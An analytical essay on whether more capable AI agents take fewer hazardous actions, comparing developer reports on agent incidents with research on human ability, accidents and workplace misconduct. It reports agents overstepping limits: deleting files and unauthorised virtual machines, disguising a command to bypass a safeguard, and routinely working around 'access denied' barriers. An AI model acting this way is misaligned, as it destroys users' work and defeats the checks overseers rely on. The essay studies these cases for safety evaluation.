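# Does greater general capability make an agent act more safely?

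## What the question means and how hazardous actions are counted

An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, manage files and handle correspondence, so a failure can destroy things as well as misinform people. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent may delete the wrong folder because it has confused two paths. Or it may delete a large folder that the user told it to leave alone, because doing so frees enough space to complete the task. The user loses files in both cases. A more capable model would presumably confuse paths less often, but it is much less obvious that it would leave the forbidden folder alone more often.

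The question is whether agents built on more capable models take hazardous actions more often than agents built on weaker ones, less often, or about as often. Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

### Errors and violations

A hazardous action is one that causes harm or creates a serious chance of it. An agent that wipes a folder has taken a hazardous action even if the folder happens to have a backup. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) similarly separates workers' safety-related behaviour from outcomes such as accidents and injuries, partly because outcomes are rare and therefore harder to predict. If we counted only the disasters agents cause, we would also have very few cases, and luck would have decided many of them.

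An error is a hazardous action taken by mistake, and a violation is a knowing departure from a rule or instruction. The psychologist James Reason drew this distinction in his work on human error. He and his colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they did various wrong things at the wheel. Errors and violations formed separate clusters in the answers, and only violations declined with age. The drivers were reporting on themselves, so some of the pattern may reflect differences in candour. Reason thought that errors come from how a person processes information, while violations come from motives and social circumstances. If he was right, greater capability should mainly affect errors, and its effect on violations is hard to predict.

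HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, further divides errors into slips, lapses and misjudgements. Slips and lapses are actions that do not go as planned, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step, and they happen even to highly trained people doing familiar work. A misjudgement is doing the wrong thing while believing it is right, typically because the task is new or the training was poor. According to HSE, violations are rarely malicious. Workers usually skip a procedure to get the job done efficiently, often where the task or equipment is poorly designed.

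Agents do all of this too. In July 2026 users reported that GPT-5.6, a model from OpenAI, had unexpectedly deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the model would try to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's home folder, to set up a temporary folder, and would then delete the real home folder by "an honest mistake". According to the news site The Decoder, these slips mostly happened where users had given the model full access without the usual protections, and OpenAI described them as extremely rare.

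An example of a violation appears in the April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the report on abilities and safety published with the model. An automatic safeguard blocked an early version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the command.

A breach counts as "knowing" here if the model's written reasoning, or internal activity that researchers can decode, represents the action as forbidden while the model carries it out. This definition does not depend on whether models have minds. Anthropic reported such evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals while its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive.

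Many cases are hard to classify, for agents as well as people. HSE warns that people often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a user who authorised the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it ran its destructive clean-up on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and some unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI's summary does not establish whether this was a misjudgement or a violation. It was a misjudgement if the model took the second set for the machines the user meant, and a violation if its reasoning registered that the permission covered only the three named machines.

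Accounts of the home-folder deletions classify them differently. One calls them an "honest mistake", while the OECD's AI incident register has an entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), whose AI-generated explanation gives the cause as "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". The entry also covers lost databases, so the two accounts may not describe exactly the same events, but their labels suggest quite different remedies.

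### Ability and propensity

People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Psychologists call what these tests have in common general mental ability, and estimate it from a battery of tests or an IQ score. The counterpart for models is general capability, a composite of scores on many knowledge, reasoning and task benchmarks.

Composites differ in what they include. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, averaged standardised scores on two tests, MMLU (exam-style questions across many subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They note that both tests measure static knowledge, not planning or tool use. A model could therefore rank high on their composite and still use a shell poorly, for example by deleting the wrong folder.

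Propensity is how often an agent does something when it is able to and has the opportunity. When an agent leaves a forbidden folder alone, this is evidence about its propensity if it could have deleted the folder and would have finished sooner by doing so, but not if it was unable to use the delete command.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the task's difficulty. The model for propensities adds a second curve, so that success is likely within a range of the propensity and less likely on either side, since an agent can be too cautious or too reckless for a task. The experiments covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and a tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Systems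 with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how they performed on the tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies. Researchers use standing instructions to shift an AI model along a scale from −3 to +3, then estimate its position from its responses.

Two agents of equal capability can differ in how often they do harm, but greater capability may still make agents either more or less prone to do harm on average.

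### Rates and totals

A simple identity keeps the different counts apart:

**expected harm = opportunities × probability of a hazardous action per opportunity × average severity**

Average severity is the mean harm per hazardous action, counting those that cause no harm as zero. Exposure is how many opportunities an agent has to take a hazardous action and how much is at stake in them, so it affects the first and last terms.

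Suppose an older model takes a hazardous action once in every 1,000 actions, and its users have it take 1 million actions a day, resulting in 1,000 hazardous actions daily. Its successor takes a hazardous action only once in every 5,000 actions, but because it is more useful, people have it take 20 million actions a day, resulting in 4,000 hazardous actions. The new model is safer when measured by the rate of hazardous actions, which fell by a factor of five, but more dangerous when measured by the total, which rose by a factor of four (assuming equal severity). If each of the successor's hazardous actions also did three times the damage, because people trusted it with more important systems, expected harm would be twelve times as high as with the older model.

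The overall rate can also hide a change in the mix of errors and violations. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the older model's 1,000 daily hazardous actions were 900 errors and 100 violations, while the successor's 4,000 were 1,000 errors and 3,000 violations. Errors per action have fallen by a factor of 18, but violations per action have risen by half. Someone who saw only the combined rate would see an improvement and miss the rise in violations.

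Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin, meaning roughly that its behaviour came closest to what its developer intended, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but whose clients may be in more danger because the guide is hired for harder climbs and takes them to more remote places. The company's staff had come to use the model more broadly and with less frequent human involvement, and when it failed, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with earlier models. The risk assessment was Anthropic's judgement rather than a calculation from measured quantities.

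Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the analogy is faulty because a climber chooses a guide and a mountain, whereas most people affected by AI are more like passengers on an aircraft whose engine is the AI. This is a fair point about who consents to the risk, but it doesn't change how the risk is calculated. The danger to passengers also depends on the number of flights, the chance of failure on each and how much harm a failure does.

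Comparing the middle term between two models requires giving both the same opportunities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this with 54,218 past tasks from its staff's coding sessions. OpenAI stopped each conversation just before the last turn, had both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol produce that turn with simulated tools, and used an automatic monitor to grade the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. The monitor flagged Astra at grade 3 or above 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). At those rates, Astra would produce as many such actions as Sol if it handled only a little over twice as many tasks.

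Newer models do not always do better. When OpenAI used a similar replay earlier to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse.

These flags are useful, but they do not cleanly separate errors from violations. OpenAI's monitor counts as misaligned behaviour carelessness with destructive commands, circumvention of restrictions and misleading reports to users. The tasks also came from inside one company, so OpenAI treats the results more as a signal about internal use than as a measure of safety elsewhere.

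The choice of denominator matters at least as much. In another OpenAI test, every run began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. These figures are far above 0.135% partly because most of this behaviour was low-stakes, and partly because ordinary tasks often contain no barrier to get around. Rates per barrier and rates per task are both legitimate, but they can't be compared directly.

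As agents improve and take on longer tasks, the share of tasks in which they do something hazardous also rises relative to the share of actions that are hazardous. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hazardous, an agent will do something hazardous in about 0.1% of tasks that take 10 actions and about 2% of tasks that take 200, even though it is equally careful at each step.

### Correlations and meta-analyses

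Most of the evidence about people, and much of the evidence about models, consists of correlations. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two measurements move together. At +1 they always rise together, at −1 one always falls as the other rises, and at 0 they show neither tendency. If more capable people tend to have fewer accidents, the correlation between ability and accidents is negative.

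Small correlations can still matter. If a workforce is split into a more able and a less able half, and also into a safer and a less safe half, a correlation of 0.20 between the two divisions means that 60% of the more able workers are in the safer half, compared with 40% of the less able workers. Correlations with accidents are usually smaller than that, partly because accidents are rare.

Noise in the measurements pulls an observed correlation towards zero. People sit tests on bad days, and companies fail to record some of their accidents. Meta-analyses of people therefore often report a corrected correlation, an estimate of what the figure would be with perfect measurement:

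**corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)**

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a noiseless measure. If the observed correlation is −0.10 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, correcting for unreliability gives about −0.16. The corrected figure is the better guide to whether ability itself is related to safety. For an employer who wants to know how well test scores predict accident records, the observed correlation is more useful.

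A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question into one estimate, generally giving more weight to the larger ones. Christian and colleagues did this for workplace safety. Pooling reduces the effect of chance in individual studies, but it doesn't remove a flaw they share. If most of them relied on workers' own accounts of their accidents, the combined estimate also depends on how accurate those accounts were.

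Researchers often use a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, again from −1 to +1. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.60 between their knowledge composite and success on multi-step retail tasks. The composite's rank correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse there. Such figures can be very unstable. Two safety scores in the same study had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18.

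### Three possible answers

Greater capability could lower the rate of hazardous actions, because an agent that better understands its commands and their consequences makes fewer errors. It could also raise the rate, because an agent that is better at finding ways around obstacles will find some that its user has forbidden. Or it could have little effect on the rate, because whether an agent keeps within its limits may depend almost entirely on its training and instructions. All three can be partly right, for instance if errors fall while violations of the user's limits rise.

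Evidence about people is worth consulting first because it is the longest record of how ability relates to safe conduct. Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their accidents, offences and behaviour at work for generations. Language models have acted as agents for only a few years, and developers replace them too quickly for anyone to follow one for long. The findings about people may not carry over to models, but they give some idea of how large an effect to expect.

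## Cognitive ability and accidents among drivers and conscripts

Research on who has accidents began during the First World War, and many later studies compared drivers' scores on psychological tests with their crashes. The results conflicted, and earlier reviewers had summarized them only in prose. In 1991 the psychologists Winfred Arthur, Gerald Barrett and Ralph Alexander pooled them in a meta-analysis that allowed for sampling error, the chance variation from studying a limited number of people. They sorted the predictors into four classes: information processing, cognitive ability, personality, and demographic or biographical facts.

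Cognitive ability predicted accidents, but so did selective attention (the narrower skill of picking out what matters and ignoring the rest), regard for authority, and locus of control (whether people attribute what happens to them to their own actions or to outside forces). The researchers rated these results as between moderate and marginal.

Some newer meta-analyses focus on older drivers, because licensing authorities want a cheap way to find the unsafe ones. *Cognitive predictors of unsafe driving in older drivers* (Mathias and Lucas, 2009) combined 21 studies of drivers over 55. The best predictors varied by outcome. A paper-folding task was among the best for on-road driving, and clock drawing was among the best for simulator driving. Only the Useful Field of View test, which measures how quickly someone takes in objects at the centre and edges of their vision, was a good predictor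 of on-road driving, simulator driving and reported driving problems alike.

*Cognitive correlates of reduced driving performance in healthy older adults* (Stefanidis, Mieran and colleagues, 2023) found moderate correlations between driving performance and the two harder parts of that test, but none for its easiest part. Block design, a pattern-copying task from standard IQ batteries, also correlated moderately with driving performance. A short screening test for dementia did not, probably because nearly all healthy people get close to full marks on it. These results fit the older finding about attention. But they come from people whose abilities are declining at different speeds, and they mostly concern the quality of driving, so they are weak evidence about whether a bright 30-year-old crashes less often than an average one.

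### Test scores at 18 and injuries later

Military conscription records provide far larger samples of younger people. For decades Sweden tested almost every young man at about 18, and its personal identification numbers let researchers link the scores to later hospital records. The army's tests covered synonyms, written instructions, and spatial and technical problems. One group followed 1,109,475 of these men for an average of 24 years. In that time, 198,133 of them (17.9%) went into hospital at least once with an unintentional injury.

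The researchers reported the link with test scores as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.15 means that, at any given time, the event occurs at a 15% higher rate in one group than in another. Here the ratios compare men whose scores differ by one standard deviation, which is 15 points on the usual IQ scale.

| Reason for admission | Hazard ratio per standard deviation lower score |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 1.53 |
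| Fire | 1.36 |
| Road traffic accident | 1.25 |
| Complications of medical care | 1.20 |
| Fall | 1.17 |
| Any unintentional injury | 1.15 |

These figures are adjusted for confounders, other factors that could produce the pattern by themselves. The risk changed step by step across the whole range of scores, so a small group of very low scorers doesn't explain the pattern. Drowning was the only cause with no clear link to scores. If the ratio compounds, men whose scores are 30 points apart differ by a factor of about 1.56 (1.25 × 1.25) in their rate of road injuries.

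Some of the differences in the table may reflect greater exposure to risk rather than mistakes that brighter men avoid. Lower scorers had more medical complications, with a gradient slightly steeper than the one for falls, even though patients rarely cause complications of their own surgery. Men in poorer health presumably have more operations and therefore more opportunities for one to go wrong. Lower scorers could similarly have more fires and road accidents if they live in more dangerous buildings or work in more dangerous jobs.

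Head injuries raise the same doubt. *Cognitive Performance in Late Adolescence and the Subsequent Risk of Subdural Hematoma* concerns bleeding between the brain and the skull, which usually follows a blow to the head. Swedish conscripts in the lowest fifth for intelligence had 2.31 times the rate of these bleeds as those in the highest fifth. Across the tests of ability, education and physical fitness, the strongest links were with bleeds that followed an assault. Some assault victims will have misjudged a situation, but where a man lives and who he spends his evenings with surely also affect his risk of being assaulted.

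Intelligence test scores show a steeper gradient for deaths than for hospital admissions. In *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death* (2013), Falkstedt, Sorjonen and colleagues followed 42,192 men from about age 40 to 57, out of 49,321 whom Sweden conscripted in 1969 and 1970. In that time 416 died of injuries. Compared with men who scored above about 110, men who scored below about 90 died of injuries at 2.58 times the rate, and men in between at 1.57 times the rate. These deaths include suicides, homicides and all other violent deaths, so they are a loose measure of accidents.

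Psychologists also interviewed each of these conscripts for 20 to 30 minutes and rated their emotional stability, initiative and sense of responsibility. Men with low ratings died of injuries at 2.39 times the rate of men with high ratings, so a short interview about character predicted fatal injury almost as well as a full set of ability tests. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.30 with the test results, so this was probably not just because they reflected ability.

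The link also appears outside Sweden and in a cohort that includes women. In 1990 Brian O'Toole reported higher road mortality among lower-scoring Australian servicemen. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* covers a Scottish cohort of both sexes over the 68 years after they took an intelligence test in childhood. The hazard ratio for death from injury was 0.81 per standard deviation increase in score. This is equivalent to about 1.23 per standard deviation decrease, very close to the Swedish figure for road injuries.

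### Why the correlations are so small

In a population where 17.9% of people are ever admitted to hospital, a hazard ratio of 1.15 corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.06 between test score and admission. The correlation is this small in large part because admission is rare, which mathematically lowers the correlation for any predictor, however good.

Suppose each person has an accident rate λ, the number of accidents they would average per year if they could live the same year over and over. Across people, λ has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The number of accidents someone has in a given year also depends on luck. The usual model for this luck is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean.

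Accident counts then vary for two reasons. People differ in λ, which contributes σ² to the variance, and luck contributes μ on average, so the total variance is μ + σ². The luck has nothing to do with λ, so the covariance between λ and the count is just σ². A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

**highest possible correlation = σ² ÷ (σ × √(μ + σ²)) = σ ÷ √(μ + σ²)**

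If a population averages 0.1 accidents per person a year, and people's expected rates (λ) have a standard deviation of 0.05, then even exact knowledge of each person's λ would give a correlation of only 0.05 ÷ √0.1025, or 0.16, with one year's accidents. Over ten years, the mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The highest possible correlation then rises to 0.45, because luck evens out more over a longer period.

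A real test's correlation with accidents is weaker than the ceiling. If its scores correlate −0.30 with λ and are otherwise unrelated to accidents, we should expect them to correlate about −0.05 with accidents over one year and −0.13 over ten years. Someone who saw only the one-year figure might well conclude that the test was useless.

De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, made the same point with a simulation of 5 million drivers. They assumed an exponential distribution of accident rates, in which most drivers have low rates and a few have very high ones. A perfect predictor of a driver's accident rate correlated at 0.58 with the number of accidents when drivers averaged 0.5 accidents, which is typical of self-reports over three years. The correlation fell to 0.37 when they averaged 0.16, which is typical of official records for the same length of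 time.

Their example of how this goes wrong is a 1957 paper whose author asked 346 Californian drivers for the fastest speed they had ever driven on a highway. The answers correlated at 0.11 with recorded accidents, and the author suggested reconsidering the value of enforcing speed limits. But only 19% of the drivers had been in an accident, so no measure of speed could have produced a large correlation.

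The ceiling depends heavily on how much people's true accident rates differ. With the same average of 0.5 accidents, it falls from 0.58 to 0.38 if the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and to 0.14 if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody observes λ directly, so we can't tell from a small correlation alone whether the predictor is poor or people hardly differ. Real ceilings are probably even lower, since a driver's risk changes over time and the worst drivers may die or lose their driving jobs before anyone studies them.

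Hazard ratios don't have this problem. Luck in who gets injured makes a hazard ratio less precise, but doesn't pull it systematically towards 1, and with almost 200,000 injured men the Swedish estimates are very precise. They are therefore a better guide to the size of the link than correlations from a few hundred drivers. (Noise in the test scores still weakens both.)

### Errors, violations and traffic offences

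None of the studies so far separates accidents caused by errors from those caused by violations. The best evidence on this distinction comes from the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), which grew out of Reason's survey of drivers and scores errors and violations separately.

A meta-analysis by de Winter and colleagues found that the accidents people reported correlated at 0.13 with their violation scores (67 samples, 57,480 participants) and at 0.09 with their error scores (56 samples, 66,028 participants). A correlation of 0.13 is less than a quarter of the possible maximum if accident rates follow the simulation's exponential pattern, but close to the maximum if they follow the narrow bell curve. The bell curve would make a self-report questionnaire an almost perfect measure of accident risk. That is hard to believe, so either accident rates differ more between drivers than the bell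 curve assumes, or something has inflated the correlation.

The correlation may well be inflated, because the same person reports both the driving behaviour and the crashes. Someone who is frank about speeding is probably also frank about crashes. The psychologist Anders af Wåhlberg and his collaborators think this accounts for nearly all of the correlation, and that any real association is "too small to be of any practical or theoretical significance". Official records partly support this view. Across the few samples with registered accidents, the average correlation with accidents was 0.04 for violations and −0.03 for errors. But many of those samples were small, and in one only 24 of 651 motorcyclists had a crash on record.

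Repeated measurement gives better evidence that the link is real. A British study surveyed new drivers four times in the three years after they got their licences, and 975 of them gave complete answers. In single surveys, the correlation with accidents averaged 0.14 for violations and 0.11 for errors. When de Winter and colleagues combined all four surveys, the correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.19. Such a rise is expected if the questionnaire measures something lasting about a driver, but it would also occur if some drivers were consistently franker than others in their answers.

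Violations and errors each predicted accidents even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and mileage. When they put both scores into one model, violations kept most of their predictive power but errors lost most of theirs. In one version of the analysis, the remaining contribution of errors was indistinguishable from zero.

This is only weak evidence that crashes come mainly from people who break rules, because people are bad at reporting their own errors. They know when they are speeding, but often don't notice that they failed to check a mirror. Crash risk drops steeply in the first few years of driving as skill improves, yet DBQ error scores stay about the same over that period, so the error scale evidently misses much of what makes novices dangerous. Other research cited by de Winter and colleagues attributes about half of all road accidents to unintentional error.

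Two further findings suggest that the error and violation scales measure different things. In one study, error scores correlated at about 0.35 with scores on hazard perception tests, while violation scores correlated at about 0.10. Violation scores also correlated at 0.24 with measured driving speed, while error scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.08). This fits Reason's view that errors and violations have separate origins. If he is right, ability can reduce accidents only to the extent that errors cause them. Some simulator studies found that drivers who broke more rules made slightly fewer errors, which may mean that skilled drivers are more willing to break rules.

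Records of traffic offences measure violations without relying on drivers to report their own habits honestly. Researchers pooled 144 correlations between offences and crashes from 99 studies and found an average of 0.18 over a mean period of 3.2 years. The individual results vary widely, partly for the reason given above. The correlation was 0.02 among about 3.5 million Australian drivers, who averaged only 0.01 crashes each in two years, and 0.37 among 13,809 young American drivers, who averaged one crash each over about seven years. Age also contributes to that gap, because offences generally predict crashes better among young drivers.

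The average of 0.18 probably overstates how much breaking the rules raises the risk of a crash. Within the same country, studies that relied on drivers' own reports tended to find stronger links than studies of official records, even after accounting for the number of crashes. Police also issue tickets because of crashes, and in Californian records from the 1960s, the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.23 when researchers left out offences connected with a crash. Finally, a person who drives twice as far has roughly twice the opportunity both to get a ticket and to crash, even if they drive no worse than anyone else.

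### Education, work and miles driven

Confounding is a bigger problem for the link between ability and injury. A man with a low score at 18 is more likely to leave school early, do manual work and earn less. Among the Swedish men whom Falkstedt and colleagues followed, test scores correlated at 0.55 with education and 0.48 with occupational class. On the army's nine-point scale, senior non-manual employees averaged 6.9 and unskilled manual workers 4.3. Unskilled manual workers spend more time around machinery, ladders and heavy loads, so they would have more injuries even if they were as careful as non-manual employees.

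Adjusting for education considerably weakens the link between intelligence and accidents. Lawlor, Clark and Leon (2007), in *Associations between childhood intelligence and hospital admissions for unintentional injuries in adulthood*, followed 11,103 people born in Aberdeen in the 1950s, of whom 1,043 were admitted to hospital with an unintentional injury. Each standard deviation increase in childhood intelligence score was associated with a 25% lower rate of admission, or 15% after adjusting for education. *IQ in early adulthood and mortality by middle age* (2009), which covers over a million Swedish men, found that controlling for education also markedly weakened the link between IQ and deaths from all causes.

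Conversely, Falkstedt and colleagues asked how far ability explains the effect of education. Men at the very bottom of the educational scale died of injuries at 4.37 times the rate of men at the very top. Adjusting for test scores cut this ratio to 3.02, and adding the psychologists' ratings of character cut it to 2.81. Education and ability therefore each explain part of the other's association with fatal injury, but a large educational gap remains after both adjustments.

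How to interpret these adjustments depends on how education is related to ability and accidents. If ability helps a man stay in school, and schooling gets him a safer desk job, then education is one of the ways ability protects him, and adjusting for it removes part of a real effect. If well-off parents give their children both more schooling and safer surroundings, and schooling raises test scores, then the unadjusted figure overstates the effect of ability. Both are probably true to some extent, and the statistics can't separate them.

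Comparing siblings partly solves the problem, because children of the same parents share much of their background. *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) studied 727 Scots who had taken part in a national survey of intelligence in 1947 and 1,580 of their younger siblings. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with a 24% lower death rate, and adjusting for shared family factors changed this only slightly, so parents' class probably doesn't explain most of the link between ability and survival. However, the study counted deaths from all causes into old age, and few of those are accidents. Siblings also go on to different jobs, so the comparison doesn't control for hazards at work.

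Distance driven is harder to account for. None of the linked Swedish registers recorded how far a man drove or how many hours he spent on a roof. In the identity for expected harm, the cohorts therefore measure the product of opportunities, probability and severity per person per year, not the probability per opportunity, and they count only injuries that led to hospital admission or death. On the roads, this could bias the comparison in either direction. Higher scorers may be safer per mile than the figures suggest if they own more cars and drive further. But if lower scorers do more of their driving at night or in older vehicles, the difference per mile under the same conditions may be smaller.

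These studies support the claim that people who score higher have fewer serious injuries, roughly 15 to 25% fewer per standard deviation both overall and on the road, and that family background is unlikely to be the main reason. I think they also make it plausible that ability prevents some errors, because injuries become less common as scores rise across the whole range, and the pattern appears for nearly every kind of accident. But they can't show how much of the difference would remain among people who faced the same hazards for the same number of hours. Workers who do the same job for the same employer come closer to that comparison, and their supervisors sometimes record broken rules as well as injuries.

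## Cognitive ability and rule-breaking at work

Psychologists use the term "counterproductive work behaviour" (misconduct for short) for employees' deliberate acts against their organisation or colleagues. It includes theft, sabotage and abuse, but also gossip and overlong breaks, so much of it isn't hazardous. But nearly all of it is violations rather than errors, which makes it a good test of Reason's view that violations come from motives and social circumstances.

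### Why ability might restrain people

In *Cognitive ability predicts objectively measured counterproductive work behaviors*, Dilchert, Ones and colleagues (2007) proposed that cognitive ability inhibits misconduct because able people foresee its consequences. On this account, an able cashier tempted to steal from the till leaves the money alone because she expects the missing cash to lead to an inquiry and her dismissal, while a less able cashier may think only of the money.

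The idea that cognitive ability is linked to rule-breaking at work comes from research on crime. People with lower test scores commit more delinquent acts, even after researchers control for social class. The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought this was because people with low IQs "fail to adequately and realistically imagine the future consequences of their actions".

Foresight restrains people only if they are tempted to break a rule and expect bad consequences. A cashier who can accurately predict the consequences of a theft can also tell when there will be none. Matusik (2020) therefore argues in *Fluid Reasoning as a Predictor of Deviant Workplace Behaviors* that greater cognitive ability should reduce misconduct that other people can see and increase misconduct that is easy to hide.

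There is less support for another version of the hypothesis, that more able people behave better because they reason better about right and wrong. Harris (2020), in *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on the Link Between Personality*, notes that moral reasoning might not predict delinquency at all once researchers control for verbal ability.

### Police records and pooled studies

Dilchert and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a large sample of applicants for law enforcement jobs. They compared the applicants' scores on a standard ability test with the incidents of misconduct that their organisations formally recorded. Applicants with higher scores had less recorded misconduct, but level of education did not predict it. Corgnet, Hernán Gonzalez and Mateo (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection and the Diligent Worker*, give the correlations with test scores as −0.21 for acts such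 as destroying property and −0.36 for acts such as physical violence.

These correlations are surprisingly large, given that formal incidents are presumably rare and rarity limits correlations with misconduct, as it does with accidents. The figures may be corrected correlations, in which case the raw correlations would be weaker.

Bernd Marcus and colleagues mostly failed to find the link in two further studies, published in 2009 as a direct response. In the first, a field study, ability had no significant relation to misconduct, most of which was directed at the organisation. In the second, a laboratory study, they used a 50-item questionnaire and objective checks for things like stolen pencils. Only lateness for the session was associated with lower ability.

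Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, pooled the available research. The corrected correlation between ability and misconduct was −0.02 across 35 samples, practically zero, while the corrected correlation between ability and helpful behaviour, such as volunteering for extra work, was 0.23 across 43 samples. Personality mattered much more than ability for misconduct, about as much for helpful behaviour, and much less for performance of the job's main tasks.

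*Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022) estimated all of these relationships with one model. It used 896 correlations from 201 samples, all with data collected since 1990. The table gives the paper's corrected correlations with general mental ability.

| Outcome | Rated by other people | Measured objectively |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in training | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Task performance | 0.23 | 0.37 |
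| Helpful behaviour | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Misconduct | −0.07 | −0.21 |

The −0.21 supports Dilchert and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. The model estimates a single adjustment for objective measurement and applies it to every outcome, which is why the two columns differ by exactly 0.14 in every row. The figure is therefore not an average of studies that compared test scores with recorded misconduct. It depends on the assumption that switching from ratings to records strengthens the link with misconduct by as much as it strengthens the link with, say, sales.

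Even the link between ability and good work is weaker than psychologists long believed. Sackett and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The observed correlation between ability and overall job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. An influential estimate from 1998 was 0.51. If ability and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that about 55% of the more able half of a workforce are also in the better-performing half. A correlation of −0.02 between ability and misconduct would mean that 51% of them are in the better-behaved half.

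Some researchers reply that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of how well people work. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a large US Army project in which ability had a corrected correlation of only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. If so, ability is much more closely related to how well people can do a job than to what others see them do. This resembles the difference between capability and propensity in models.

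Nye and colleagues also looked at narrower abilities, such as processing speed (how fast someone does simple mental tasks) and quantitative knowledge, and called the correlations with misconduct negligible for every ability. Adding the narrower abilities to general ability improved the prediction of task performance, training and helpful behaviour, but the researchers didn't test whether it improved the prediction of misconduct.

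Their estimates for objectively measured misconduct vary from −0.12 for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) to −0.31 for quantitative knowledge. However, the model uses a single adjustment per ability for all outcomes, so quantitative knowledge may appear to reduce misconduct mainly because people who have it do better at their tasks and training. Nye and Wee (2025), in *Do general mental ability and narrow abilities predict counterproductive work behavior?*, still describe direct research on the question as relatively scarce.

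### What workers admit and what supervisors notice

The average of −0.02 combines results that differ by source. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found that workers with higher cognitive ability reported committing at least as much misconduct as other workers did, but committed slightly less according to supervisors' ratings and official records.

Later accounts disagree about how certain this difference is. Harris writes that the 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the ranges of values compatible with the data) include zero for both kinds of report. Matusik writes that the two intervals don't overlap, and that the one for self-reports runs from −0.01 to 0.11. They can't both be right, because two intervals that include zero must overlap. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best*, supports Matusik's version by reporting that the link between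 ability and less misconduct was significant once the researchers left out self-reports.

One explanation is that abler people misbehave as much as others but get caught less. Criminologists had already raised this possibility for crime. Suppose two groups of workers each commit 200 acts of misconduct a year, and the employer detects 10% of the acts in the less able group and 7% in the more able group. The records will show 20 acts against 14, so the abler group will look 30% better behaved although its conduct is identical. (Undetected misbehaviour by AI agents creates the same problem.)

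Supervisors might also give able workers the benefit of the doubt. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the difference, because supervisors' ratings and more objective measures gave similar results. But official records can also miss rule-breaking, since they contain only what someone noticed and wrote down.

Another explanation is that the two kinds of measure capture different acts. Supervisors can easily see a worker leave early or shout at a colleague. They are less likely to see a theft or learn who started a rumour, and the worker responsible may be the only person who can report it. If abler people commit fewer of the visible acts but as many or more of the hidden ones, both sets of results could be accurate.

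The best evidence on cognitive ability and rule-breaking at work comes from *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study*, in which Roberts, Harms and colleagues followed 930 people for 23 years. According to Matusik's summary, children with higher IQ scores were more likely as working adults to steal money or materials from their employer and to use company equipment, such as cars, for private purposes. This held after the researchers controlled for teenage conduct problems, criminal convictions, personality and features of the job.

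Roberts and colleagues suggested that people with higher cognitive ability may feel more entitled, or may get jobs with different opportunities to break rules. The second explanation concerns opportunity rather than inclination, since someone without access to a company car cannot misuse it. Statistical controls for job features may not fully capture such differences.

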